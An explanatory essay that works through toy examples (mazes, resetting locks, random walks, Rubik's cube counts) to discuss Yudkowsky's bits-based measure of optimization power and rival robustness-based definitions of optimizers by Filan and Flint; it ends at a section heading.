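# Why plans that reach a goal are improbable under random action, and what this says about optimization power

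## How rarely random action reaches a goal

Few sequences of actions lead to any particular outcome that is hard to reach. An agent that acts at random therefore almost never produces such an outcome, and an agent that produces it reliably must in some way be selecting from the small share of sequences that lead there. This point comes from the theory of search and sequential decisions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to define a measure of "optimization power" in his essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) uses it to define "hard tasks", such as curing cancer, as tasks with a large search space and many actions to take, where only a very small set of action sequences succeeds. The definition also requires novel and diverse obstacles, and a task that one can specify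 only by its outcome. The paper attaches no number to "very small", and it is hard to see how anyone could for curing cancer. The number is easy to work out in toy cases, which also show where the claim fails.

An action sequence is an ordered list of actions. It is a plan if an agent chooses it because of the outcome it leads to. Random action means choosing uniformly from the available actions at every step.

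### Counting the sequences

Suppose an agent makes $d$ choices in a row and has $b$ options each time. There are $b^d$ possible action sequences. If $k$ of them reach the goal, random action reaches it with probability $k/b^d$.

A maze with ten forks, each offering a left or right turn, has $2^{10} = 1,024$ possible sequences of turns. If only one leads to the exit, a random walker gets out with probability 1/1,024. If two lead out, the probability is 2/1,024, or 1/512. These probabilities can be expressed in bits, where each bit is one halving of probability. Escape is improbable by 10 bits in the maze with one way out and by 9 bits in the maze with two. In general, if there are $d$ choices with $b$ options each, and $k$ sequences reach the goal, the figure is $d \log_2 b - \log_2 k$ bits. Each extra fork in the maze adds a bit if the number of ways out stays the same, and doubling the number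 of ways out removes one. A fork at which both branches lead on to the exit adds nothing, because it doubles $k$ along with the total number of sequences.

Making a thousand times as many attempts makes up for only ten more forks. With ten forks and a fresh random run each time, the walker needs 1,024 runs on average and has even odds of escaping within 710. At one run per second, the average wait is about 17 minutes. With thirty forks it is 34 years, and with sixty it is about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

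A fixed list of turns is enough in this maze because nothing in the maze happens by chance. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use the same simplification in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, because in a deterministic environment a learner only has to learn a sequence of actions. Now suppose that the exit route changes at random on every run, and that a lamp at each fork shows which way to turn. No list of ten turns written in advance has more than a 1/1,024 chance of reaching the exit, but the rule "follow the lamp" succeeds every time. A rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible history of observations is called a policy, and unlike a fixed sequence, it can respond to the lamps. Random action still reaches the exit in one run out of 1,024 on average, since its turns don't depend on the lamps.

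### What counts as a hit

Every sequence of ten turns has probability 1/1,024, including those that end at a blank wall. A random walker always produces a sequence this improbable, so the improbability doesn't show whether anyone was aiming for a goal. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty with thirty coin flips. He asks how we can know that no mind wanted exactly the string that came up, even if it looks like noise. Random flips would produce that string with a probability of about one in a billion whether or not a mind wanted it.

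The claim therefore has to be about a set of outcomes, defined by something other than the fact that one of them happened. The usual choice is the target set, which contains every outcome at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieved. For example, on a test with ten true-or-false questions, a guesser gets a perfect score once in 1,024 tests on average. If a student scores eight, the target set contains the 56 of the 1,024 possible answer sheets that score eight or more (45 with eight right, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), so the result is improbable by about 4.2 bits. It would be wrong to credit the student with 10 bits just because guessing had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that exact answer sheet.

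The figure also depends on what counts as random behaviour. This is defined by the baseline distribution, the probabilities assigned to plans or outcomes before any optimization. The baseline has been uniform in the examples so far, but it need not be. Suppose the way out of the maze is to turn right ten times. A walker who habitually turns right nine times in ten has about a 35 percent chance of escaping, which is an improbability of 1.5 bits. In the same maze, escape is improbable by 33 bits for a walker who turns left nine times in ten.

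*Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this. It defines a search problem as a finite search space, a target set within it, and a source of information about the elements of the space. Uniform random sampling hits the target with a probability equal to the size of the target divided by the size of the space, and the paper measures the advantage of any other method over random sampling in bits. A walker who escapes the ten-fork maze half the time has a 9-bit advantage. The paper also proves that, for a given method with given information, the targets on which it has a large advantage are rare. For example, a walker who always turns right escapes only one of the 1,024 possible mazes with ten forks and one way out, so the walker's average success rate across them is 1 in 1,024, the same as for random action. To beat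 random action in a particular maze, the walker needs a habit or information that fits that maze.

### A corridor and a lock

Random action can reach a goal even when the route is long. Suppose a walker starts at a wall at one end of a corridor, and the goal is 20 steps away. At the wall it can only step forward, and everywhere else it steps forward or back with equal probability. The chance that it walks straight to the goal is 1 in 524,288, but it reaches the goal after 400 steps on average.

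The derivation is short, and the lecture slides *First Step Analysis* set out the method. Let $m_i$ be the average number of steps that the walker needs to get from position $i$ to position $i+1$. At the wall, $m_0 = 1$. Further along, half of the time the walker moves forward at once, and half of the time it slips back and has to regain the lost position before it tries again. So

$$m_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{i-1} + m_i),$$

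which simplifies to $m_i = m_{i-1} + 2$. The successive stages take 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on steps, and the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, the result that the course notes *Markov Chains 2* (2020) state for this walk. (If the walker wastes half its moves at the wall by bumping into it, the average for 20 steps rises to 420.)

The formula $k/b^d$ still holds here, but $k$ is much larger because the walker can correct any wrong step, so a huge number of long, wandering sequences also reach the goal. About 63 percent of walks arrive within 400 steps, so success within that time has an improbability of less than one bit.

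If we replace the corridor with a two-button lock that opens after 20 correct presses in a row and resets on any wrong press, someone pressing at random needs 2,097,150 presses on average. This is equivalent to waiting for 20 heads in a row from a fair coin, for which *Expected rolls to get n consecutive Heads* derives the formula $2^{n+1} - 2$. Counting attempts gives the same result. Each attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, so opening the lock takes 1,048,576 attempts on average, and because most attempts fail on the first or second press, their average length is just under two presses.

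At one move per second, the corridor takes under seven minutes and the lock takes 24 days. Doubling the length of each increases the time to 27 minutes for the corridor and roughly 70,000 years for the lock.

The corridor is no longer easy to cross if the walker tends to drift away from the goal. If two moves in three carry it back, it can still recover from every error, but the average time to reach a goal 20 steps away rises to about 4.2 million moves. If two in three carry it forward instead, the average is about 56. *Markov Chains 2* gives the general pattern. The time grows in proportion to the distance when the drift is towards the goal, with the square of the distance when there is no drift, and exponentially when the drift is away from the goal.

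| Average number of random moves to reach the goal | 20 steps away | 40 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor sloping towards the goal | 56 | 116 |
| Level corridor | 400 | 1,600 |
| Lock that resets on an error | 2,097,150 | about 2.2 trillion |
| Corridor sloping away from the goal | about 4.2 million | about 4.4 trillion |

Random action easily reaches some goals because many outcomes satisfy them. Randomly shuffling ten books on a tidy shelf will almost certainly make a mess of it. But only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is alphabetical, so the improbability of a random shuffle producing it is nearly 22 bits.

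Random action fails under fairly specific conditions. The goal must be narrow, and reaching it must take many choices that matter. Errors must cause large setbacks or be irreversible, or the environment must keep pushing the agent back. The time available must also be short compared with the time wandering would take. A short time limit can make even the level corridor difficult, since only about 9 percent of walkers reach the end within 100 steps. These conditions trade off against one another. For example, a lock with three buttons to press in order has a narrow goal and doesn't tolerate errors, but a child pressing buttons at random will open it because the sequence is so short.

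### Games and grid worlds

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by trial, error and reward, have studied the lock for decades because their programs often explore at random. According to *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016), Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that a simple learner that sometimes acts at random needs a number of observations exponential in the number of steps to the goal. The textbook treatment in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a harsher lock, in which one wrong action ends the attempt and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. The probability that random actions open this lock shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

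An environment's structure partly determines which of the two pictures fits it. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, look for features that make random exploration work. One is a symmetry in which each action that leads from one situation to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a floor, have this symmetry. In such worlds, the time a random walk needs to try everything at least once grows only polynomially with the size of the world, as in the level corridor. By contrast, a random walk takes on the order of $2^n$ steps to cross a chain that sends the agent back to the start, although an agent that knows the way crosses it in $n$.

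Liu and Brunskill extend the contrast to two Atari video games. They treat Pong as roughly symmetric and Montezuma's Revenge, where a trap kills the explorer and returns it to the starting point, as a chain. This is more of an analogy than a measurement, since Pong is symmetric only if they describe it by the ball's angle and ignore its speed. Still, the analogy fits the record, because Montezuma's Revenge was notoriously hard for early game-playing programs that explored at random and Pong was not.

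### What feedback changes

A goal can be easy for an agent that learns even when $k/b^d$ is tiny. Random action takes two million presses to open the resetting lock, but someone with a notepad needs at most 230. A reset means the last press was wrong, so the person writes down the other button and works forward one position at a time.

If a lock gives feedback only after all 20 presses, the notepad helps only by preventing repeated combinations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this is close to the best anyone can do in general. When exactly one of $A^T$ action sequences earns a reward and there are no other hints, a learner may have to try about half of them for an even chance of finding it. For this lock, that takes about 10.5 million presses, compared with about 14.5 million for repeated random guessing. An agent that opens such a lock on the first attempt almost certainly had information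 about the combination.

Suppose, finally, that after each full entry the lock displays how many of the 20 presses were right. The target is as small as before, but 21 entries are now always enough, because the person can make one entry, then change one press at a time and see whether the number goes up or down.

Real environments often give this kind of helpful feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments, mostly shortened Atari games and other game levels, and computed how much reward random play would collect on average after each possible action. In about two-thirds of them, an agent that always takes the action with the highest average plays optimally. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, also succeeded more often in these environments, finding an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 that had this property and in 15 of the 51 that did not. For the first 50 moves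 of the Atari game Freeway, a worst-case calculation from the number of possible action sequences suggests that a learner would need over $10^{25}$ steps, but PPO and another standard algorithm each needed fewer than 1.5 million. These games last only 10 to 200 steps and have no chance events, though *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the theory to environments that do. The results are not enough to assume that a problem like curing cancer gives feedback as helpful as Freeway's.

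People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what the improbability measures. Ten bits could reflect the agent's ability, or mostly the maze and the chosen baseline. Hitting a small target also may not require planning, in the sense of using a model of consequences to compare actions before taking them. The person with the notepad does very little planning. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a learner that keeps no map and only remembers a value for each action in each situation. In any deterministic world of $n$ situations where every situation is reachable from every other, this learner finds a goal within a number of steps of order $n^3$, while random action can need exponentially many.

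An outcome can be improbable without being dangerous. An alphabetical bookshelf, for example, is improbable by 22 bits and harms nobody. Showing that a small target set is also dangerous requires a further premise about what the successful sequences have in common.

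## The view that optimization power is improbability, measured in bits

Yudkowsky's proposal treats the improbability as a measure of whatever brought the outcome about. To score a process by the definition in *Measuring Optimization Power*, we need two things. One is its preference ordering, a ranking of all the possible outcomes. The other is a measure on those outcomes, which says how much weight each one carries. If there are finitely many, we can simply count them. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the target set's share of the total weight. For an outcome $x$ and a measure $\mu$ with a total weight of 1,

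$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \mu(\{y : y \text{ is at least as good as } x\}).$$

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, had described the same method some weeks earlier, using a car as the example. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost no arrangement of that many atoms is a vehicle. Some arrangements would make a faster or safer car, but the Corolla's score is still enormous because the arrangements at least as good as it are a tiny share of the total.

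With $N$ equally weighted outcomes and a single best one, the highest possible score is $\log_2 N$ bits. The worst outcome scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good. A random pick scores $k$ bits or more with probability at most $1/2^k$. When there are very many outcomes and no ties, random picks average about 1.4 bits, so a small positive score is weak evidence of optimization.

The score depends only on rank, not on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that will either save or destroy the world. Forcing it to the right setting is worth one bit, but naming all six numbers in a lottery that draws six from 49 is worth nearly 24. *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion thread from 2012, opens by pointing out that an AI could find a solution ten thousand bits more improbable than the human one but only slightly better. A participant replies that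 this reflects the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are already worth 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, another hundred bits can't add more than 0.01. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can infer an AI's impact from its bits.

Yudkowsky also notes that setting the switch removes one bit of disorder from something people care about. The second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so disorder can fall relative to a preference ordering even though physical entropy does not. If people cared equally about every detail of the world, including the photons, there would be nowhere to put the disorder and optimization would be impossible.

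### From outcomes to plans

The definition so far applies to outcomes, while the maze and lock calculations applied to action sequences. The two match if an outcome's probability is defined as the chance that random actions produce it.

Suppose there are $b^d$ possible action sequences and the environment is deterministic, so that each sequence $s$ leads to one outcome $f(s)$. Let the weight of any set of outcomes be the probability that random action ends in it, which is the number of sequences leading there divided by $b^d$. Substituting this into the definition gives

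$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of sequences } s \text{ with } f(s) \text{ at least as good as } x}{b^d}.$$

Optimization power is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of action sequences that do at least as well. If $k$ of the $b^d$ sequences do at least as well, it equals $d \log_2 b - \log_2 k$ bits.

When chance affects the outcome, a plan's result is an unreliable guide to its quality. In the sixth point of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky therefore scores the plan itself. This requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number to measure how much better one outcome is than another. A plan's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under the plan. The plan's score is the negative logarithm of the fraction of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high.

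The score depends on whose probabilities go into the average. As Yudkowsky notes, an observer who knows less than the planner will underestimate the planner's optimization power. An observer who thinks all lottery tickets are equally good gives no credit for choosing one, even to a player who has rigged the draw. The observer can notice the mistake when the player's tickets keep doing better than expected.

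### Solving a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, and only one is solved. If all positions count equally, solving the cube takes 65.2 bits of optimization power.

Each of the cube's six faces can make a quarter turn either way or a half turn, so there are 18 possible turns at every step and $18^{20}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, plans of 20 turns. Any particular plan is improbable by 83.4 bits. That is 18 bits more than the improbability of the solved position, because many different plans solve the same cube.

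Every sequence of turns solves exactly one starting position, the one you get by performing the sequence backwards on a solved cube. The average number of 20-turn solutions per position is therefore $18^{20}$ divided by the number of positions, or about 290,000. If random turns mix the cube well, a thoroughly scrambled cube has roughly this many solutions. The base-2 logarithm of 290,000 is about 18, which accounts for the difference between the two counts, so both give 65 bits.

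The two measures give different results for a cube that is one quarter turn from solved. If all positions are treated as equally likely, solving it still counts as 65.2 bits of optimization. But if the solver has one turn to make, a random turn has a 1 in 18 chance of solving the cube, which is only 4.2 bits.

Allowing 20 turns doesn't restore the agreement. The missing quarter turn can be made in two moves (a half turn and a quarter turn back, in either order), and the other 18 moves can be nine pairs, each consisting of any turn followed by its reverse. These sequences alone give $2 \times 18^9$ solutions, nearly 400 billion, so the improbability is at most 45 bits. Twenty random turns don't mix this cube well, and they are far more likely to end at the solved position than at a typical one.

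Counting outcomes can also give too low a figure. A lock is either open or shut, so opening it counts as one bit if the two outcomes are weighted equally. But if the lock has two buttons and opens only for one sequence of 20 presses, with no second attempt, random presses have a 1 in 2^20 chance of opening it, which is 20 bits of improbability.

| Bits for reaching the goal | All outcomes count equally | Random action sets the weights |
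|---|---|---|
| Well-scrambled cube, 20 turns | 65.2 | about 65 |
| Cube one quarter turn from solved, 20 turns | 65.2 | at most 45 |
| Cube one quarter turn from solved, 1 turn | 65.2 | 4.2 |
| Two-button lock, 20 presses | 1 | 20 |

Yudkowsky's definition assumes a measure but doesn't specify which one. A reader of his follow-up essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) asked how to choose it, since real solutions aren't discrete items that we can count. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, as they do exact Bayesian updating. That is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves open which column of the table to use. A claim about how rarely random action succeeds has to use the right-hand one.

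He does use the choice of baseline to explain a common judgement about AI. People tend to start from what seems obvious to a human and give credit only for solutions that would take a human some effort. On that baseline a program that can't manage the obvious solutions looks stupid, however far it outdoes random noise. (A solution obvious to a human might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find.)

### Improbability as evidence of an optimizer

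The score also measures how surprising an outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. An outcome at least as good as one that scores 30 bits would then have about a one in a billion chance of occurring. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them.

The optimizing process need not be a mind. Yudkowsky says that natural selection produced rabbits by keeping useful mutations over billions of years. Audiences sometimes object that creationists make the same argument about improbability when they say that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that this is improbable but says creationists overlook natural selection.

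A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found a flaw in inferring an optimizer from this score. The score uses the probability of the actual outcome or anything better, as p-values do. Bayesian evidence instead depends on how probable the actual outcome is if an optimizer is at work, compared with how probable it is if none is. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though random action does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

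The same commenter suggested that the inference would hold if an optimizer were as likely to produce any one number of bits as any other. If an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, its probability of scoring between 10 and 11 bits is 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 2,048 for pure chance. Such a score favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, far less than 1,024 to 1. A score between 4 and 5 bits is evidence against an optimizer, by about 3 to 1. At 65 bits the evidence in favour exceeds $10^{17}$ to 1. So the objection is correct, and it matters most for modest scores and whenever we already have firm expectations about how capable the optimizer would be.

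The measure also depends on knowing what the supposed optimizer prefers. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without a narrow enough prior on preferences, we could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the minimum message length principle, by which the best explanation is the one that minimizes the total length of the explanation and the data described with its help. A supposed preference therefore has to save more bits in describing what happens than it takes to state.

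If we suppose that a mind wanted exactly the string that came up in the thirty coin flips, we save the 30 bits needed to describe the string. But stating the preference also takes 30 bits, and supposing that the mind exists takes more. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* makes the same point with a prior over utility functions, which gives a very low probability to the hypothesis that a lottery wanted one particular set of six numbers to win.

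Suppose somebody keeps solving well-scrambled cubes, and it takes 100 bits to say that an agent wants each face to be a single colour. After one solved cube, this explanation has saved 65 bits, fewer than it took to state. After two, it has saved 130, for a net saving of 30. The figure of 100 is invented, but stating such an explanation always takes some fixed number of bits. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most of the things we usefully describe as optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we watch them, so those bits can be spread over many observations.

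Some systems have no ordering to infer. In evolution, one variant of a gene can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first. We then can't count the outcomes "at least as good" as the actual one, and Yudkowsky declines to call the cycle optimization. In other cases, we can recognize optimization without knowing the final goal. He imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity extremely well whatever the aliens want it for.

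Attributing a goal to a system must also save bits compared with the best alternative description. Saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads saves nothing, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans either, because it could predict their behavior from the workings of their brains.

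### Intelligence and the cost of search

An exhaustive search that runs long enough will find the best outcome and get the maximum score. Tim Tyler objected that exhaustive search will usually be the "best" algorithm if the measure ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources used.

Yudkowsky uses a separate word, "intelligence", for what Tyler wanted to capture, and defines it as efficient cross-domain optimization. An intelligent optimizer must achieve a high score with limited resources and on many different kinds of problem. By this standard, natural selection is a powerful but stupid optimizer. It built the butterfly, which human engineers still can't do, but it needed billions of years and a global ecosystem. Yudkowsky finds beavers' dam-building a less interesting kind of optimization than human intelligence because beavers can't optimize across many kinds of problem.

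Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this makes little sense and proposed borrowing the production function from economics, which describes how output on a task changes with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky replies that economists rely on market prices to compare unlike inputs, and that a measure of intelligence can't take somebody else's valuations for granted. But he also admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving". For example, if one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio of bits to operations is the same, yet he suspects that the second mind has the better design.

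A comparison with random search supports him. Finding a 40-bit outcome by picking at random takes an average of $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, attempts. If each attempt takes one operation, the first mind does about as well as random guessing. An 80-bit outcome takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ attempts, so the second mind is some 600 billion times as efficient as guessing. Dividing bits by operations hides nearly all of this difference because bits are a logarithmic measure and operations are a plain count.

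Yudkowsky falls back on a more modest claim, that of two systems with the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent. There may be no single figure for comparing systems with different resources. The modest claim is enough for him to judge evolution less intelligent than human engineers, since he thinks that engineers given 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

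Another reply to Tyler's objection in the 2012 thread is that limits on effort already count, because the score depends on the outcome the system actually achieves. A machine that tries a billion random 20-turn sequences per second on a scrambled cube needs around 1,400 years on average to solve it. If someone will smash the machine in a year, it has less than one chance in a thousand of solving the cube. If the only preference is for a solved cube, an unsolved one scores zero, since every position is at least as good.

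Tyler largely accepted this, but pointed out that someone has to specify the limits. Exhaustive search gets a different score with ten minutes than with ten years. His opponent answered by scoring the whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply. On this view, an algorithm on its own has no optimization power. This answers the objection, but anyone who quotes a figure in bits also has to say how long the system had and what it ran on.

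### Large problems that are easy

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that the size of the target relative to the space is a poor measure of the optimizer's power. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is misleading. Phil Goetz gave the example of searching for the point nearest the centre of a space. Enlarging the space makes the target a smaller share of it, which raises the score in bits without limit but doesn't make the task harder.

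In the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a commenter called Toby gave an example in which the number of bits doesn't match the difficulty of the task. A program of a few lines can print ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder, but it counts as fewer bits because far more strings qualify. *How to measure optimisation power* includes a cleaner comparison, between subtracting two numbers and finding values that make a logical formula true. We can choose examples of the two tasks in which a random guess is equally likely to succeed. Subtraction is trivial, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for all logical formulas.

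Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on the solver. Someone who didn't notice that all the digits must match, and could only submit strings to a yes-or-no tester, would find this task harder than the song. The task feels effortless to a person who sees the pattern at once because devising the short program took no noticeable work. Yudkowsky separates that work from what the program then does. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, put in their effort once and could then win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to find good moves in each game. He therefore thinks the fair comparison is between Kasparov and Deep Blue.

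This defends the definition but concedes most of Legg's point. Yudkowsky introduced the number as a way to "quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", and Legg answered that something with a very high score should then be a powerful mind. A program that prints the same digit ten million times scores very high but clearly isn't a powerful mind. Similarly, opening a 20-press lock is worth 20 bits whether or not the lock displays the number of correct presses, although the display cuts the entries needed from possibly hundreds of thousands to at most 21. Bits are useful for comparing two optimizers on the same problem with the same baseline. They can't be used to rank optimizers on different problems, and a large number of bits doesn't show that the search was hard.

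### Wealth and luck

Hanson asked how optimization power differs from ordinary wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since they can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of inventing one. Yudkowsky agreed that the bits alone don't measure intelligence. He told another commenter that people who lose their limbs become less powerful, but must be very intelligent if they can still shape the world to their wishes.

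A reader of *Optimization* asked whether an optimizer's energy supply should count as part of it. The reader's example was two identical computers buried on the Moon, running the same software. Only one has enough energy within reach to get itself out, so their effects on the future will differ enormously. The answer depends on the baseline. A rich person might get a scrambled Rubik's Cube solved by phoning a champion. If the baseline counts all positions of the cube equally, the result measures 65 bits, and the champion's skill accounts for most of them. If the baseline is dialling at random from a list of 16 numbers, one of which reaches the champion, the result measures 4 bits. Using a random choice among the agent's available actions as the baseline removes much of the credit for wealth, because wealth makes good outcomes easier to reach even by accident.

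Luck is harder to remove from the score. If 1,048,576 people each guess 20 coin flips, on average one of them gets every flip right and scores 20 bits without any skill. Scoring plans by expected utility gives every guess zero bits, because all the guesses were equally good in advance, but it requires knowing the probabilities. Yudkowsky instead proposes measuring the consequences repeatedly, since the lucky guesser will almost certainly get at least one of the next 20 flips wrong.

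With repeated trials, we have to decide how to combine the scores. The walker who escapes the ten-fork maze half the time has a 9-bit advantage over random action, but scores 10 bits on each success and 0 on each failure, for an average of 5. The average describes a typical run, while the 9 bits describe how much more reliable the walker is than chance. Later proposals also try to account for how much better an outcome is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reports that one of them breaks down if someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

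In his exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky said he would call something an optimization process only if it reached the same goal on multiple occasions, under different conditions and from different starting points. The formula doesn't include this requirement, which a single improbable outcome can't meet.

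## The view that robustness or predictability, not improbability, marks an optimizer

Several later writers think improbability is the wrong test for an optimizer, because an object with no goal can make an outcome far more likely than it would otherwise be. They want a definition that excludes such objects.

### A bottle cap and a liver

The AI researcher Daniel Filan gives the best-known example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Water in an open bottle tends to spill or evaporate, and a lid keeps it in. Suppose an open bottle in a rucksack would arrive full once in 1,024 trips, and a closed one always does. Relative to the open bottle, arriving full is improbable by 10 bits, the same as escaping the ten-fork maze. But the lid is just a rigid object, and if anyone optimized here, it was the person who designed it.

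Filan argues against any definition by which a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. He includes Yudkowsky's definition, though he admits that the lid doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky's message-length argument already excludes the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than one that attributes a preference to it. Filan is uneasy with that argument because a program could optimize badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and he thinks it should still count as an optimizer.

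Filan's other example, his own liver, has no such short description. Without it he would die and stop earning, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. One reader suggested calling such things "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that this would make the Earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* draws a more helpful distinction, between behaviour that some process has selected for its outcome and behaviour that follows from predictions of the outcome. Evolution selected what the liver does, but the liver makes no predictions about money.

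Filan later described a counterexample in the other direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go and choosing each move because it makes him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, but he is clearly not optimizing to lose. A commenter answered that Filan might be optimizing to win by his own play. That rescues the definition, but the test rules out little if we can revise the goal whenever it gives the wrong answer.

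Filan wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could recognize an optimizer before running it. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes such a definition from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which an optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The lid and the liver do no such search, so they are not optimizers under this definition. Applying it to a trained neural network is much harder, because someone first has to work out what the network computes.

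### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint identifies optimizers by how they respond to interference, rather than by how unlikely their results are. In *The ground of optimization* he defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, and rolls back if someone pushes it partway up. It is not robust to changes in its shape, since a cube would stay where it was. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier in the ball's path, the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, and that a system optimizes more strongly if it can reach its target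 despite more kinds of disturbance.

A heated house with a thermostat also fits. If someone opens a window in January, the room cools, the heating comes on and the temperature returns to 20 degrees. A power cut pushes the system out of its basin. Turning the dial changes the target but leaves the rest of the behaviour intact, a property that Flint calls retargetability. The ball is barely retargetable, since no tiny change to the valley will send the ball elsewhere.

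In his house-building example, a sealed chamber contains the builders, their food, the materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day. The system can also recover from moved timber or a changed starting arrangement, though not from losing all the builders.

By contrast, billiard balls on a table come to rest in a different pattern if someone moves one of them, and a satellite pushed off its orbit stays in the new one, so neither is an optimizing system. The bottle with its lid is not one either, because the water only stays where it already was. The target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. A commenter on *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* made a similar distinction by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle even when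 people tried hard to remove it.

Flint's treatment of the liver is less satisfying. He says that the person, the liver and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree, which can regrow from its stump, also has no separate part that does the optimizing. That may be right about trees, but Filan wanted to know which programs a programmer should worry about, and that requires separating the program from its surroundings.

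### Where the two approaches disagree

A walker who escapes the ten-fork maze by following a memorized list of turns scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If we move the walker to another fork halfway through, the rest of the list leads to a wall. The walker and the maze are therefore not an optimizing system in Flint's sense, at least with respect to the walker's position.

The reverse happens in the level corridor. A walker that steps forward and back at random, stopping when it reaches the goal, has no advantage over random action. But it eventually reaches the goal from every starting point, even if somebody carries it back to the wall, so it satisfies Flint's definition. So does a person pressing buttons at random on the resetting lock, who will open it after about two million presses. Flint suggests a time limit because every physical system eventually decays. A limit would also help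 here, because within 2,000 moves the walker almost always reaches the goal but the person almost never opens the lock.

Yudkowsky's answer for the ball depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline treats the valley's 1,024 resting places as equally likely, a ball at the lowest one scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity, the score is zero. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", because most people care about optimization that is surprising or impressive.

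Suppose that every temperature from 5 to 35 degrees is equally likely. A room that stays within half a degree of 20 then scores 4.9 bits, even on a mild day when the heating never comes on. We would learn more about the thermostat by opening a window in winter than by taking another reading. However, Yudkowsky's measure lets us score a finished house that nobody saw being built, while Flint's definition requires someone to know what would have happened if the walls had come down.

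The robustness view also fits some programs awkwardly. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by gradient descent, improving its estimate step by step, recovers if someone overwrites the estimate. A program that solves for the lowest point by algebra produces the same answer in one pass and has no estimate to restore. We can treat the whole computer as the system and its initial state as the starting point, but few people would say that only the step-by-step program optimizes.

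### Altair's ordering and the grouping of outcomes

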